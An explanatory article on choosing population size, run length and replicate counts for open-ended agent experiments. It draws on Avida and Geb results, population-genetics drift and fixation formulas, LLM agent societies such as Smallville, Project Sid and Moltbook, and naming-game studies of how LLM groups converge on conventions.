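# How Many Agents and How Long a Run Open-Ended Agent Experiments Need

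## What open-ended agent experiments are and what "large enough" means

In an open-ended agent experiment, researchers put many programs into a shared environment, set them no common task, let them run, and record what behaviour appears. The environment is usually a sandbox (a closed or restricted world for study), though some of the largest are public websites. Experiments with evolving programs go back to the 1950s. Since 2023, researchers have also worked with societies of language-model agents. Each agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses the actions, usually with a memory and some tools.

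Most people run these experiments to learn something about evolution in general, or about what large numbers of AI agents will do once they work alongside each other for months. But a computer holds far fewer agents than an ecosystem or an economy, and limited budgets cut runs short. The number of agents, the length of the run and the number of repeats needed before a finding holds for anything larger depend a good deal on what the researcher claims to have found.

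### Programs that reproduce and programs that talk

In artificial life, the older tradition, programs copy themselves with errors, and the copies compete for something scarce. The classic case is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Its short machine-code programs copy themselves inside a computer's memory and compete for room and processor time. Avida grew out of the same idea, but gives extra processor time to programs that can carry out certain logical operations. Geb, designed by Channon, is a two-dimensional world whose inhabitants move and interact under the control of small neural networks specified by their genes. *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* lists following, fighting, fleeing and mimicry among the behaviours that evolved there. Reproduction in Geb depends on how the inhabitants deal with each other, not on a score.

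*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for societies of language-model agents with Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents. Each agent keeps a running log, in plain English, of what it has observed. When an agent has to act, the program selects the most relevant, recent and important log entries and passes them to the language model, which generates the agent's next action or speech. From time to time, the model also draws broader conclusions from the log and makes plans, both of which are added to the log.

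Such agents usually have no offspring, and all they pass to one another is text. In Emergence World, a simulated town that Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built for long runs, a new agent can appear only if the existing agents vote for it, and none appeared in the 15-day runs they report.

In artificial life, "open-ended" means more than having no fixed goal. Taylor, Bedau and colleagues (2016), in *Open-Ended Evolution*, loosely define an open-ended system as one that keeps producing novel organisms and never settles into a state "beyond which nothing fundamentally new occurs". Some researchers also require that the most complex organisms become more complex over time. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, extend the idea to processes that are not biological or even evolutionary, so a society of language-model agents could qualify in principle,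 though it is doubtful that any existing one does. In *Project Sid*, a set of experiments by the company Altera in the video game Minecraft, Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) concede that their agents cannot invent democracy or money from scratch, because the underlying models learned from existing human knowledge.

### Counting agents

The population size, N, is the number of agents alive at the same time in one world. In Geb, a square world of side L can hold at most L² agents, so Channon's worlds with sides of 10, 20, 40 and 80 could hold up to 100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400 agents.

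N is much harder to determine on public platforms. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 27 January 2026. By February it had about 2.6 million registered agents, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026). *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces a homepage count of more than 2.8 million. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) recorded 78 days of activity and found that only 175,886 agents had posted, about 7% of the registered number. Those agents wrote 2.6 million posts, or about one post per agent every five days.

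*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) gives nearly the same count, 175,036 over 61 days, but notes that Moltbook does not verify who is behind an account. The data therefore can't show whether a post came from an agent acting on its own, an agent following a person's directions, or a person typing. This is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' description of Moltbook as having no human users in the loop. Many of the agents also work as personal assistants or coding tools, so they are partly shaped by what happens off the site.

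The same gap is smaller on Chirper.ai, an older site that resembles Twitter and has only language-model agents as users. *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports over 65,000 agents. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics in Large Language Model Agents* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026), which uses only English posts, reports 32,000 active ones. For most questions the active count is the one to use, because an account that never acts doesn't influence the others.

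### What counts as time

In artificial life, the natural unit of time is the generation, the time it takes the population to replace itself once. Channon's runs lasted about three million time steps and went through billions of reproductions. In a world with room for 6,400 individuals, a billion births is more than 150,000 generations. Some of the runs took years of computing, but that hardly matters here because a faster machine would have produced the same history sooner.

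Agents that do not reproduce have no generations. If the experimenter has them meet in pairs, a convenient unit of run length is the round, which is N pairwise interactions among N agents, so each agent takes part in two on average. The unit scales with N because 1,000 interactions give ten agents a long shared history (100 rounds) but give 1,000 agents almost none (one round).

In freer settings, the closest equivalent to an agent's age is how much memory it has accumulated. A Smallville agent's language model doesn't change during a run, but its memory log grows and its behaviour changes with it. Park and colleagues noticed this within two simulated days. As agents learned of more places, some started going to the bar for lunch. An agent called Isabella, who rarely turned down other agents' suggestions for a party, came to share their interests.

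On Chirper.ai the shift went on much longer. Hashemi and Macy found that agents' posts resembled their original personality prompts less over time. Meanwhile, agents linked by a follow became more alike, by a factor of about six over a year, and the same happened among 4,805 agents that had started with no personality prompt. An experiment of a few days would have missed most of this.

Days are a poor common measure, though, because simulated time can run faster than real time. Four hours of Minecraft are twelve days inside the game. Exposure can be measured in agent-days, where one agent-day is one agent running for one day. The largest Project Sid run that Ahn and colleagues analysed had 500 agents and lasted 9,000 seconds, which is 52 agent-days in real time and 3,750 in game time. Ten agents for 15 days in Emergence World come to at most 150. (Akkil and colleagues call those days "real-time"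 in one place and "simulated" in another, but their world keeps New York time, so the two should coincide.) Project Sid is therefore about a third of the size of Emergence World if measured in real time, and 25 times as large if measured in game time.

How much each agent did seems a better measure of a run's length than elapsed time. In one set of Project Sid runs, each agent formed a new social goal every five to ten seconds, or 120 to 240 goals in a 20-minute run. The average active Moltbook agent wrote 15 posts in 78 days. The comparison is loose, since a goal is not a post and Moltbook agents also comment and vote, but it suggests that a run lasting more days does not necessarily contain more activity per agent.

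### The sizes and durations researchers have used

A run is one history of one world, and its run length is how long that history lasts, in whichever of these units fits. A replicate run independently repeats the whole experiment from the same starting conditions. Repeats matter because runs that start the same way can develop differently. Park and colleagues wanted to compare their full agents with versions that lacked parts of the memory system. They did not re-run the town for each version, because the towns would have diverged too much to compare. Instead, every version answered interview questions from the same stored memories.

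The figures below come from work on each experiment itself, except the registered count for Moltbook, which is a platform total. Secondhand comparisons can mislead. Akkil and colleagues say Smallville ran for one to seven simulated days, but Park and colleagues report two. Li and colleagues say Project Sid had about 1,000 agents. Ahn and colleagues did start Project Sid societies of more than 1,000 agents, but the game server could not keep up and agents occasionally stopped responding, so the published analysis uses the run with 500.

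| Experiment | Agents in one world | Run length | Runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geb | at most 100 to 6,400 | about 3 million time steps | 20 per setting | Channon |
| Smallville | 25 | 2 simulated days | 1 | Park and colleagues |
| Project Sid, division of labour | 30 | 20 minutes | 3 per condition | Ahn and colleagues |
| Project Sid, tax laws | 29 | 20 minutes | 4 per condition | Ahn and colleagues |
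| Project Sid, friendships | 50 | over 4 hours (12 in-game days) | 1 shown | Ahn and colleagues |
| Project Sid, memes and religion | 500 | 2.5 hours | 1 | Ahn and colleagues |
| Emergence World | 10 | 15 days | several per setting, 1 shown | Akkil and colleagues |
| Chirper.ai | over 65,000 in total; 32,000 active in English | April 2023 to May 2024 (English data) | 1 | Zhu and colleagues; Hashemi and Macy |
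| Moltbook | about 2.6 million registered; 175,886 that posted | 78 days | 1 | Li and colleagues; Gautam and colleagues |

Project Sid did three or four runs with about 30 agents but only one with 500. Money is probably part of the reason. Simulating two days in Smallville cost Park and colleagues thousands of dollars in model fees and took several real days. On public platforms, other people pay for the agents, but experiments can't be repeated. For example, nobody can restart Moltbook from 27 January to see whether it goes the same way.

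### Three claims a study can make

The most modest claim covers only the world that the researcher ran. Before the Smallville run began, Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party and another, Sam, the intention to run for mayor. Two simulated days later, 13 of the 25 agents, including Isabella, knew about the party, and eight, including Sam, knew about his candidacy. Five of the 12 agents invited to the party came. The researchers traced each agent's knowledge to a specific conversation in its log to confirm that the agent had not made it up.

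Twenty-five agents, two days and a single run are enough to show that news can spread among such agents and bring some of them to the right place at the right time, because one clear case proves that something is possible. That is too little evidence to claim that about half of such a town will hear of a party. Both pieces of news started with one agent, yet one reached 52% of the town and the other 32%, and we cannot tell from a single run how much of that gap comes from the news itself and how much from who happened to meet whom.

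A claim about larger populations of the same agents also requires some idea of how the result changes with N. Over the two days in Smallville, the share of pairs of agents who knew each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74. In a town of 25, that means each agent ended up knowing about 18 others on average. If the same share held in a town of 2,500, each would know about 1,850 others, which is too many to meet in two days. So the share reached in two days must fall as the town grows, and a run at one size is not enough to work out how fast.

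Ahn and colleagues come closer to a finding about size. In their 500-agent run, they found that agents in towns talked about more memes per head than agents in the countryside, and they concluded that memes need a threshold population density to spread. The layout of that world implies that the towns started out about 16 times as dense as the countryside. This comparison shows a difference between two densities, but finding a threshold would require testing several densities in between, preferably in separate worlds, because agents in this one often moved from town to town.

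The most ambitious claim is about systems that run for longer or are more capable, and for this claim extra agents may not help at all. In one Project Sid experiment, 49 agents spent four hours gathering Minecraft items. Their combined collection levelled off at about 320 kinds, a third of what the game contains, and did so reliably in repeated runs. Four hours was long enough to find the limit on gathering, but only for those agents. Ahn and colleagues found that older language models in the same setup could not match GPT-4o, the newest model they used, and a better model might well have gone past 320. In the 500-agent world, 20 agents preached a joke religion, and the number of others who talked about it was still rising after two hours, so that run was too short to show whether the number would level off.

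Akkil and colleagues built Emergence World around this difficulty. They argue that small biases in how an agent uses tools, talks or takes risks feed back through its own memory and the agents around it, and that over weeks these can add up to behaviour that a test lasting hours would never reveal. This is plausible, and although their worlds differed only in the underlying models, every agent survived in some and none survived in others. But the argument also counts against their own experiment, because if hours do not predict weeks, it is not obvious why 15 days should predict a year. Extrapolating to a year requires evidence about how fast things were still changing when the run stopped, or a reason to think that nothing new would have started afterwards.

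## How chance outweighs selection in small populations

A trait can spread through an evolving population because it helps its carriers reproduce, which biologists call selection, or because its carriers are lucky, which they call drift. Both occur in every finite population, but drift is much stronger in small ones, so a trait that takes over a population of ten programs may be useless or even harmful. Population geneticists' formulas for the strength of drift also apply, with little change, to programs that copy themselves.

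### The Wright-Fisher model

The Wright-Fisher model, named after the geneticists Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher, is the simplest model of drift. It has a fixed population of N individuals, all of which die at the end of each generation. Each member of the next generation has one parent, drawn at random from the N old individuals. The draws are independent, so one individual can have several offspring and another none.

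If a share p of a population of N carries a gene variant, the number of carriers in the next generation is like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The expected share is still p, but the actual share varies around it with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). When p is one half, the standard deviation is about 16 percentage points per generation in a population of 10, and half a point in a population of 10,000.

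These misses accumulate because each draw starts where the last one ended. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, simulated 100 generations of this process in populations of 10 to 10,000. In the small populations, the variant soon either disappeared or replaced every alternative, which geneticists call fixation. Large populations also lose or fix the variant if nothing else intervenes, but they take far longer.

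Selection changes the expected share of carriers before the random draw. If carriers have an advantage s, meaning they leave 1 + s offspring on average for each one a non-carrier leaves, their expected share rises from p to p(1 + s)/(1 + ps), and the draw starts from this higher share. With s = 0.01 and p = 0.5, selection raises the share by a quarter of a percentage point per generation, far less than the 16 points that come from chance in a population of 10.

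### The chance that a new variant takes over

A new variant starts as a single copy. If it has no effect on reproduction, its chance of fixation is exactly 1/N. The whole population will eventually descend from just one of its present members, and without selection each of the N is equally likely to be that one. If the variant has an advantage s, its chance is approximately

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

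This version of the formula is for haploid organisms, which carry one copy of each gene, as self-copying programs do. A negative s gives the chance for a harmful variant. The table shows the results for a 1% effect in either direction.

| N | N × 0.01 | 1% disadvantage | No effect | 1% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.100 | 0.109 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 4 in 100 billion | 0.001 | 0.020 |

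At N = 10, the good, useless and bad variants are almost equally likely to take over. A researcher would have to follow about 4,000 new variants with the 1% advantage before the gap between their 0.109 chance of taking over and the useless variant's 0.100 reached two standard errors. At N = 1,000, the good variant is 20 times as likely to take over as the useless one, and the bad one has practically no chance.

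Whether chance or selection dominates depends on the product of N and s. When Ns is far below 1 in size, the formula gives a fixation probability close to 1/N, whether s is positive or negative. When Ns is far above 1, the probability for a beneficial variant is close to 2s. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* (Joshi, Halder and colleagues, 2026) puts the boundary at s ≈ 1/(2N) for an ideal population, but the change is gradual, so selection shows clearly only when Ns is well above 1. In a world of 25 individuals, a 4% advantage gives an Ns of only 1 and makes a variant a little more than twice as likely to fix as a neutral one.

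The last column also shows that growth stops helping the individual variant. Even in a huge population, 98% of variants with a 1% advantage disappear. Most go early, while there are only a few copies: about 37% of new variants leave no copy at all in the first generation. The figure of 2s goes back to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, and Bürger (2026), in *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes*, sets out the theory behind it. In a large population, a variant's first few descendants hardly compete with one another, so each line of descent survives or dies independently. Let S be the chance that a line survives for good. The line dies out only if the lines of all the first carrier's offspring die out. If the number of those offspring follows a Poisson distribution (the usual one for rare independent events) with mean 1 + s, this gives

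1 − S = e^(−(1+s)S),

and for small s the solution is about 2s. N appears nowhere in the equation.

A larger population produces more variants to try. If each birth has a chance μ of producing a certain kind of mutation, a generation of N births produces Nμ of them. In a large population, about 2sNμ useful mutations per generation go on to fixation, so useful changes accumulate faster as N grows. For useless mutations the number is Nμ × 1/N = μ, which doesn't depend on population size. Harmful mutations almost stop accumulating in a larger population.

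These results assume that N stays constant, but it may change in an open-ended world. Joshi and colleagues studied variants that change how many individuals the environment can support, for instance by using less of a shared resource. They found that a useful variant that enlarges the population can have a much better chance of taking over than 1/N or 2s. Most of the benefit comes from growth that starts while the variant is still rare and easy to lose. The constant-N results still hold when N stays far below 1/s or stays far above it.

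### Why the effective size is usually below the headcount

In the Wright-Fisher model, everyone has the same prospects. Real populations are seldom so even, and geneticists allow for this with the effective size, Ne, which is the size of an ideal Wright-Fisher population that would drift as fast as the real one. For a haploid population of constant size, Deffner and colleagues give it as

Ne = (N − 1)/σ²,

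where σ² is the variance in the number of offspring per individual. In the ideal model this variance is about 1, so Ne is about N. If a few individuals produce most of the offspring, the variance goes up and Ne goes down.

Waples (2024), in *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*, illustrates this with ten parents who have 75 offspring in total. If five parents have ten offspring each and the other five have five each, the effective size is 10.1. If one parent has 50, another has 19, six have one each and two have none, the effective size falls to 2.0. These examples use the formula for sexual species, which differs in detail.

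Bad luck can make reproduction this uneven, for example when a whole family dies in the same place. Selection can too, because fitter individuals leave more offspring. *Not Quite Lost in Translation* (2023), a study of errors in protein production, gives a formula for the effective size of a population of N individuals when fitness varies for reasons that offspring don't inherit: Ne = N/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of fitness divided by its mean. If the standard deviation is as large as the mean, the effective size is half the headcount.

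Past crashes also lower a population's effective size. Deffner and colleagues imagine a population of 1,000 that fell to ten individuals ten generations ago and then recovered. Its effective size is about 92. Drift depends on 1/N, where N is the population size, so the right average over time is the harmonic mean, which gives the smallest generations the most weight and here equals 10/(1/10 + 9/1,000) ≈ 92. Waples warns against dividing such a figure by the ordinary average headcount, because the result looks low even when the ratio of effective size to headcount was the same in every generation. That warning about the ratio is fair, but a researcher who wants to know how much drift occurred in a run still needs the harmonic mean.

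The same reasoning applies to anything that individuals copy from one another. Deffner and colleagues show that if only R members of a population serve as models for the next generation, the effective size is R, however many learners there are. A thousand agents that copied everything from five prolific posters would drift like a population of five. Effective size also depends on who can copy whom. In their simulations, networks with a few highly connected hubs lowered it, whereas networks of tight local clusters raised it slightly above the headcount. They quote measured ratios of effective size to headcount in nature from 0.19 in a species of pine to 3.69 in a species of mosquito, so effective size is usually, but not always, below the headcount.

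The reduction can change what a run is able to show. With an effective size Ne below N, the fixation formula becomes (1 − e^(−2sNe/N)) / (1 − e^(−2sNe)). In a population of 1,000 with an effective size of 100, a variant with a 1% advantage has a 0.0023 chance of fixation, compared with 0.020 if the effective size were also 1,000. That is only about twice the chance of a neutral variant, as in an ideal population of 100. The supply of new mutations still depends on N, as *Protein evolution depends on multiple distinct population size parameters* (2018) points out, so a single population size can't be used to calculate both fixation chances and mutation supply.

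### Long genomes in the smallest and largest Avida worlds

The formulas describe one variant at a time. LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, studied how drift affects a long evolutionary history in which thousands of mutations build on each other. They used Avida, which has drift built in because each new copy overwrites the program in a random cell, regardless of how good that program is.

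LaBar and Adami started with an ancestor program of 15 instructions, which contained only what it needed to copy itself. Each instruction had a 1% chance of a copying error, and copies occasionally gained or lost a single instruction. They ran 100 replicates at each of four population sizes (10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000) for 250,000 generations, and later added sizes from 20 to 90. At the end of each run, they measured the length of the fittest program and counted how many of the nine rewarded logical operations, or traits, it could perform.

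Programs grew at every population size, but they grew most in the smallest and largest populations. The median length was 35 instructions in populations of 10 and 36 in populations of 10,000. It fell as population size rose from 10 to 50, then rose again in larger populations. The median number of traits was four in populations of 10, zero in populations of 20 to 100, and one in populations of 1,000 and 10,000.

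The smallest and largest populations evolved programs of similar length, so an experiment that compared only program length at those two sizes would have missed the effect of population size. Avida keeps a complete record of ancestry, which let LaBar and Adami trace each final program back to the 15-instruction ancestor and measure how each inserted instruction had changed fitness when it appeared. In the smallest populations, a large fraction of the insertions had been slightly harmful and had spread by drift, whereas nearly all of those in the largest had been useful. Useful insertions are rare, but a population of 10,000 produces enough mutations for some to occur.

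Part of this contrast follows from how they defined "slightly harmful". They counted an insertion if it reduced fitness by less than 1/N, a limit of 10% at N = 10 but only 0.01% at N = 10,000. The definition is still reasonable, since drift can outweigh selection against reductions of roughly that size. They describe the cut-off as an approximation, and they used the headcount for N where the theory calls for the effective population size.

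The fixation formula helps explain why only the very smallest populations benefited. In such short programs, about 80% of insertions are fatal and most of the rest reduce fitness by 10% to 90%. The formula is meant for small effects, but as a rough estimate, an insertion that reduces fitness by 20% has about a 1 in 110 chance of fixation at N = 10 and effectively none at N = 100. LaBar and Adami argue that the effect should extend to larger populations in nature, because an insertion reduces the fitness of the bacterium *E. coli* by only 1% to 3%. By the same arithmetic, that would mean populations of roughly 70 to 200 bacteria, which are still very small.

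Longer programs could have gained traits for two reasons. They have more room for new functions, and they mutate more, because each extra instruction is another place for a copying error. To separate the two, LaBar and Adami ran another 100 populations of ten with the mutation rate per program held at its starting value. The median dropped from four traits to two, which was still more than at any other population size. So the extra room helped on its own, and the faster mutation accounted for the rest of the advantage.

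In a third set of runs, an insertion could only add a blank instruction, which does nothing until a later mutation changes it. Large populations could no longer gain immediately from an insertion, but the smallest and largest populations still evolved the longest programs and the most traits. Large populations evidently had more than one way to evolve longer programs.

Small populations lost their advantage when deletions were made nine times as common as insertions. Program length then rose steadily with population size, and only the largest populations had a median trait count above zero. Such a bias toward deletions is realistic, because many bacteria lose DNA more often than they gain it. Before this change, small and large populations had evolved programs of similar length, 35 and 36 instructions, but only the large populations kept their gains afterward. The cause of a gain therefore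 matters even when two population sizes give the same result.

Other features of the set-up also favoured small populations. LaBar and Adami think the minimal ancestor was probably necessary for this result, because a program with spare instructions would have let large populations benefit immediately from their greater supply of mutations. Resources were also unlimited, so one program's success at an operation didn't reduce the reward available to others. Earlier Avida work found that competition over limited rewards promotes complexity, and a population of ten may be too small to hold the variety this requires. The result could well be different in Geb, which has no fixed list of rewarded tasks.

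### Why many of the smallest populations died out

Of the 100 populations of ten programs, 47 died out before the end, compared with one of 100 at N = 20 and none at 30 or above. LaBar and Adami left the extinct populations out of their statistics, so the median of four traits describes only the 53 survivors. If the extinct populations were counted as having no traits, the median for all 100 would be close to the lowest score among the survivors. A researcher planning a single run of ten programs should expect a roughly even chance of extinction.

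In *Genome Size and the Extinction of Small Populations*, LaBar and Adami ran 100 populations at each of several sizes from 5 to 25, for up to 100,000 generations, with program length either free to change or fixed at 15. At the ordinary mutation rate, populations whose programs could grow died out more often and sooner than those with fixed-length programs. At ten times that rate, the two groups showed no clear difference.

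A mutation can leave a program unable to copy itself. The broken program still occupies a cell, and such programs can fill so many cells that no working one remains. Mutations that lengthened a program typically raised its rate of such fatal errors immediately, probably because the duplicated instructions interfered with the original ones.

To test this explanation, LaBar and Adami had Avida undo every fatal mutation as soon as it appeared. Populations of fixed-length programs then never died out, but 23 of the 100 five-member populations whose programs could grow died out anyway. In 19 of those 23, whether the last recorded program could copy itself depended on the random numbers it received as input. Such a program could pass the check for fatal mutations and fail later.

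Undoing the harmful but non-fatal mutations didn't reduce extinction at all. This differs sharply from mutational meltdown, the best-known theory of how small populations die out. In that theory, harmful mutations reduce the number of surviving offspring, so the population shrinks, drift becomes stronger, and more harmful mutations spread. In models of this process, even asexual populations of 1,000 can die out within thousands of generations. In Avida, faster programs replace slower ones and the cells fill up again, so this feedback never starts. The safe size of 30 therefore depends on Avida's rules and mutation rate. A population may need to be far larger to survive in a world where poor performance reduces the total number of offspring.

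### Crossing fitness valleys

Geneticists had long suspected that drift could sometimes be useful. Wright pictured the possible genomes as a landscape, with fitness as height. Selection moves a population uphill, so the population can get stuck on a low peak if reaching a higher one means first crossing a valley of less fit genomes. A small population can cross the valley by drift. In Wright's theory, if a species were divided into many small groups, some would cross by chance and then spread their fitter gene combinations to the others.

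Populations can also cross a fitness valley by means other than drift. Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, modelled a population in which one mutation gives an immediate benefit but allows no further improvement. Another mutation is slightly harmful, but a second mutation on top of it gives a larger benefit. They calculated how often the population ends up with the double mutant.

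In a small population, the harmful intermediate can reach fixation by drift, after which the second mutation has plenty of time to appear. Fixation of the intermediate becomes very unlikely as the population grows. In larger populations, the intermediate keeps arising in a few individuals, and occasionally one of their descendants gets the second mutation before the line dies out. Ochs and Desai call this stochastic tunnelling. If the population is large enough, double mutants appear before the simple beneficial mutation has finished spreading, and then they overtake it.

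Intermediate populations are too large for the first route and too small to benefit much from the second. Ochs and Desai describe them as the most "greedy", because they nearly always take the immediate gain. In an illustrative case, the simple mutation raises fitness by 5%, the intermediate lowers it by 1% and the double mutant raises it by 10%, with each mutation occurring once in 100,000 births. Their formulas then give a chance of crossing of about 29% at N = 10, 3% at N = 100 and 0.2% at N = 1,000. The chance rises again only in much larger populations. A researcher who tried three sizes in the range where the chance is falling would wrongly conclude that smaller is always better.

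Avida showed a similar dip at intermediate population sizes, but for a somewhat different reason. Its large populations mostly avoided the valley by finding rare insertions that were useful from the start. A complicated world probably has many such ways around a valley, which the two-option model does not include.

Experiments with bacteria partly support Wright's argument. Rozen, Habets and colleagues (2008), in *Heterogeneous Adaptive Trajectories of Small Populations on Complex Fitness Landscapes*, grew small and large populations on simple and complex nutrients. The small populations were held back on the simple nutrients, but on the complex ones they took more varied paths and could reach higher fitness than the large populations. Handel and Rozen (2009), in *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes*, found the same trade-off in simulations. When there were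 many local peaks, large populations adapted more predictably and often got trapped on one. But LaBar and Adami note that earlier evidence for a small-population advantage concerned only short-term increases in fitness.

The advantage also doesn't appear in every artificial world. In the simulated organisms of *A system for studying evolution of life-like virtual organisms* (2006), larger populations usually improved faster and levelled off at a higher fitness. Size made a large difference only below about 1,000, and populations above that all evolved in much the same way. These results average only ten populations per size, but they are enough to show that the dip at intermediate sizes is not universal. Whether it appears depends on the fitness landscape, which the researcher usually doesn't know in advance.

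### Populations that adapt to drift

Small populations also have trouble staying on a peak that consists of many small improvements. At N = 100, an improvement worth 0.1% is easily lost because the mutation that undoes it is almost neutral. LaBar and Adami (2017) proposed in *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations* that small populations therefore end up on a different kind of peak, where most mutations either have no effect or do so much damage that selection removes them even when N is small.

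They first worked this out in a model with two peaks. The higher one takes n small steps to reach, and the lower one, which is worse by an amount ε, takes a single large step. Populations below a critical size of about

1 + (n − 1) ln(1/κ)/(2ε)

mostly settle on the lower peak, where κ is the rate of beneficial mutations divided by their average benefit. With κ = 0.01 and a difference in height of 2%, the critical size is about 116 if the higher peak takes two steps, and about 460 if it takes five. The more a design depends on small refinements, the larger the population has to be to keep it.

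LaBar and Adami evolved 100 Avida populations of 100 programs and 100 populations of 10,000, each for 100,000 generations. The large populations reached somewhat higher fitness (a median of 2.05 times the ancestor's, compared with 1.85 for the small ones). To test the programs under strong drift, they took the most common program from each population and used it to start ten new populations of 50, which ran for 1,000 generations. Programs from the small populations lost a median of 1% of their fitness, compared with 6% for programs from the large populations.

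When LaBar and Adami generated every possible single mutation of each program, they found the difference they had predicted. Mutations with a small harmful effect (under 5%) made up 31% of the total for a typical large-population program and only 11% for a small-population one, though the average damage per mutation was almost identical. The difference remained when they compared programs of equal fitness from the two groups, which suggests that the small populations were not simply lower on the same fitness peak, with fewer refinements to lose.

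In a final experiment, they evolved another 100 small populations in which harmful mutations could not occur. These reached a median fitness of 2.05, the same as the large populations, and their programs lost 5% in the drift test. So with 100 programs and 100,000 generations, the small populations could find the refinements that large ones use, but under normal conditions they could not keep them.

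## How group size changes what language-model agents agree on

Language-model agents pick up one another's words, and a word can spread through a group by chance, as a gene variant can. Researchers study this by having agents agree on one of several equally good options, so the group's choice must come from chance or from some bias in the model. The number of agents largely determines which of the two decides the outcome.

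### The naming game

The usual experiment is the naming game, a model of how a population can arrive at a shared vocabulary with nobody in charge. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic version. Each agent keeps a list of names for an object, which starts empty. At each step, two random agents meet, one as speaker and the other as listener. The speaker sends a name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has that name, both delete all their other names. If not, the listener adds it. Many names circulate at first, then the lists begin to overlap, and finally one name takes over quickly.

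*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) replaced these fixed rules with language models. In each interaction, two agents simultaneously choose a name from a fixed pool. Each gains 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they don't. The prompt lists the agent's last five interactions but doesn't mention that the agent belongs to a larger group. Agents therefore have a reason to match their current partner, but not to seek agreement across the group.

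The experiments used groups of 24 agents, with ten letters as the possible names, and tested three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every group settled on a single letter. This took about 15 rounds or fewer for every model except the oldest, Llama 2, which took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, in a similar number of rounds.

Some letters won much more often than others, which wouldn't happen if the choice were arbitrary, and the favourites differed between models. The order of the letters in the prompt can't explain this, because the program shuffled it every time. When the pool was the whole alphabet, the groups always settled on A because single agents strongly preferred it before interacting with other agents. But with the ten-letter pool, Llama 2 and Claude agents showed no significant preference in their first choice, and their groups still favoured particular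 letters.

### How unbiased agents reach a biased convention

To find the source of this bias, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the pool to two letters, Q and M, and recorded how a Llama 3.1 agent responded to each possible history. In 10,000 first choices, it picked M 50.8% of the time, consistent with an even split. After one interaction, it almost always kept a letter that had matched its partner's (99.4%) and dropped one that hadn't (97.3%). This rule favors neither letter, and the overall share of M was still about even at 48.7%, but by the third interaction that share had risen to 56.3%.

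Most of the difference came from mixed histories. Agents that had failed to match twice, first with M and then with Q, went back to M 85% of the time. Those that had failed first with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Agents have such histories only after they interact, so testing single agents with empty memories can't detect this bias. As M became more common, agents also met it more often in successful interactions, which strengthened M further.

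A sample of 10,000 first choices can't rule out a true preference of about one percentage point. But the two mirror-image histories differ by about 40 points, so the result can be explained without a small preference that the first test missed.

### How chance compounds into agreement

A group can also agree when there is no bias at all. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, worked out how with a simplified model in which each agent holds a probability for each of K labels. An interaction has three steps:

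1. The program picks a speaker and a listener at random.
2. The speaker draws one label at random, according to its own probabilities, and sends it.
3. The listener moves its probabilities a fraction a of the way towards that label, so that new = (1 − a) × old + a × message.

The fraction a is the adaptation rate. Suppose the labels are Dog and Cat, every agent starts at 50% for each, and a is 0.2. If the first speaker draws Dog, the listener's probability for Dog rises to 60%. That listener is then more likely to send Dog when it speaks, and the next agent treats the message as fresh evidence, even though the first draw was random and gave no real evidence for Dog. Repeated many times, this can bring the whole group to Dog, though another run could just as well end on Cat. Tanaka calls this process memetic drift, after genetic drift.

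The randomness comes from each speaker drawing a single label from its probabilities. If speakers sent their full probabilities instead, a group that started at 50% would stay there, because every message would match what the listener already had. A message with m independently drawn labels is an intermediate case. Its mix of labels is closer to the speaker's probabilities, and its variance is 1/m that of a single-label message.

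Tanaka measures agreement by averaging the agents' probabilities for each label, squaring the averages and adding them up. This quantity, U, equals 1/K when all labels are equally popular and 1 when everyone uses the same one. A single interaction changes one agent out of N, so it moves the group average by an amount proportional to a/N. In a neutral group these moves have no preferred direction, and U grows with their squares. From an even start, the expected gain per interaction is

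(a²/(mN²)) × (1 − 1/K).

If the agents' probabilities stay similar to one another, U after t interactions is roughly

U(t) = 1 − (1 − 1/K) e^(−a²t/(mN²)).

The number of interactions needed to reach any given level of agreement is therefore proportional to mN²/a². Doubling the group quadruples the number of interactions but only doubles the number of rounds.

### The crossover size

To add a bias, Tanaka multiplies the odds that a speaker sends the favoured label by e^h. With h = 0.01, an agent that is otherwise evenly split sends the favoured label 50.25% of the time. For two labels and an even start, the probability that the favoured one takes over the group is approximately

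1 / (1 + e^(−G)), where G = mNh/a.

G measures the strength of the bias relative to random variation. In each round, the bias shifts the group average by an amount proportional to ah, while random draws add a variance proportional to a²/(mN). Dividing the first by the second gives mNh/a. The genetic theory of drift uses the same formula for fixation, with Ns in place of G and a starting share of one copy in N instead of one half.

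The table shows how often the favoured label wins when m = 1 and a = 0.2.

| Bias h | Evenly split agent sends the favoured label | N = 8 | N = 24 | N = 800 | Crossover size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.025% | 51% | 53% | 98% | 200 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 60% | 77% | over 99.9% | 20 |
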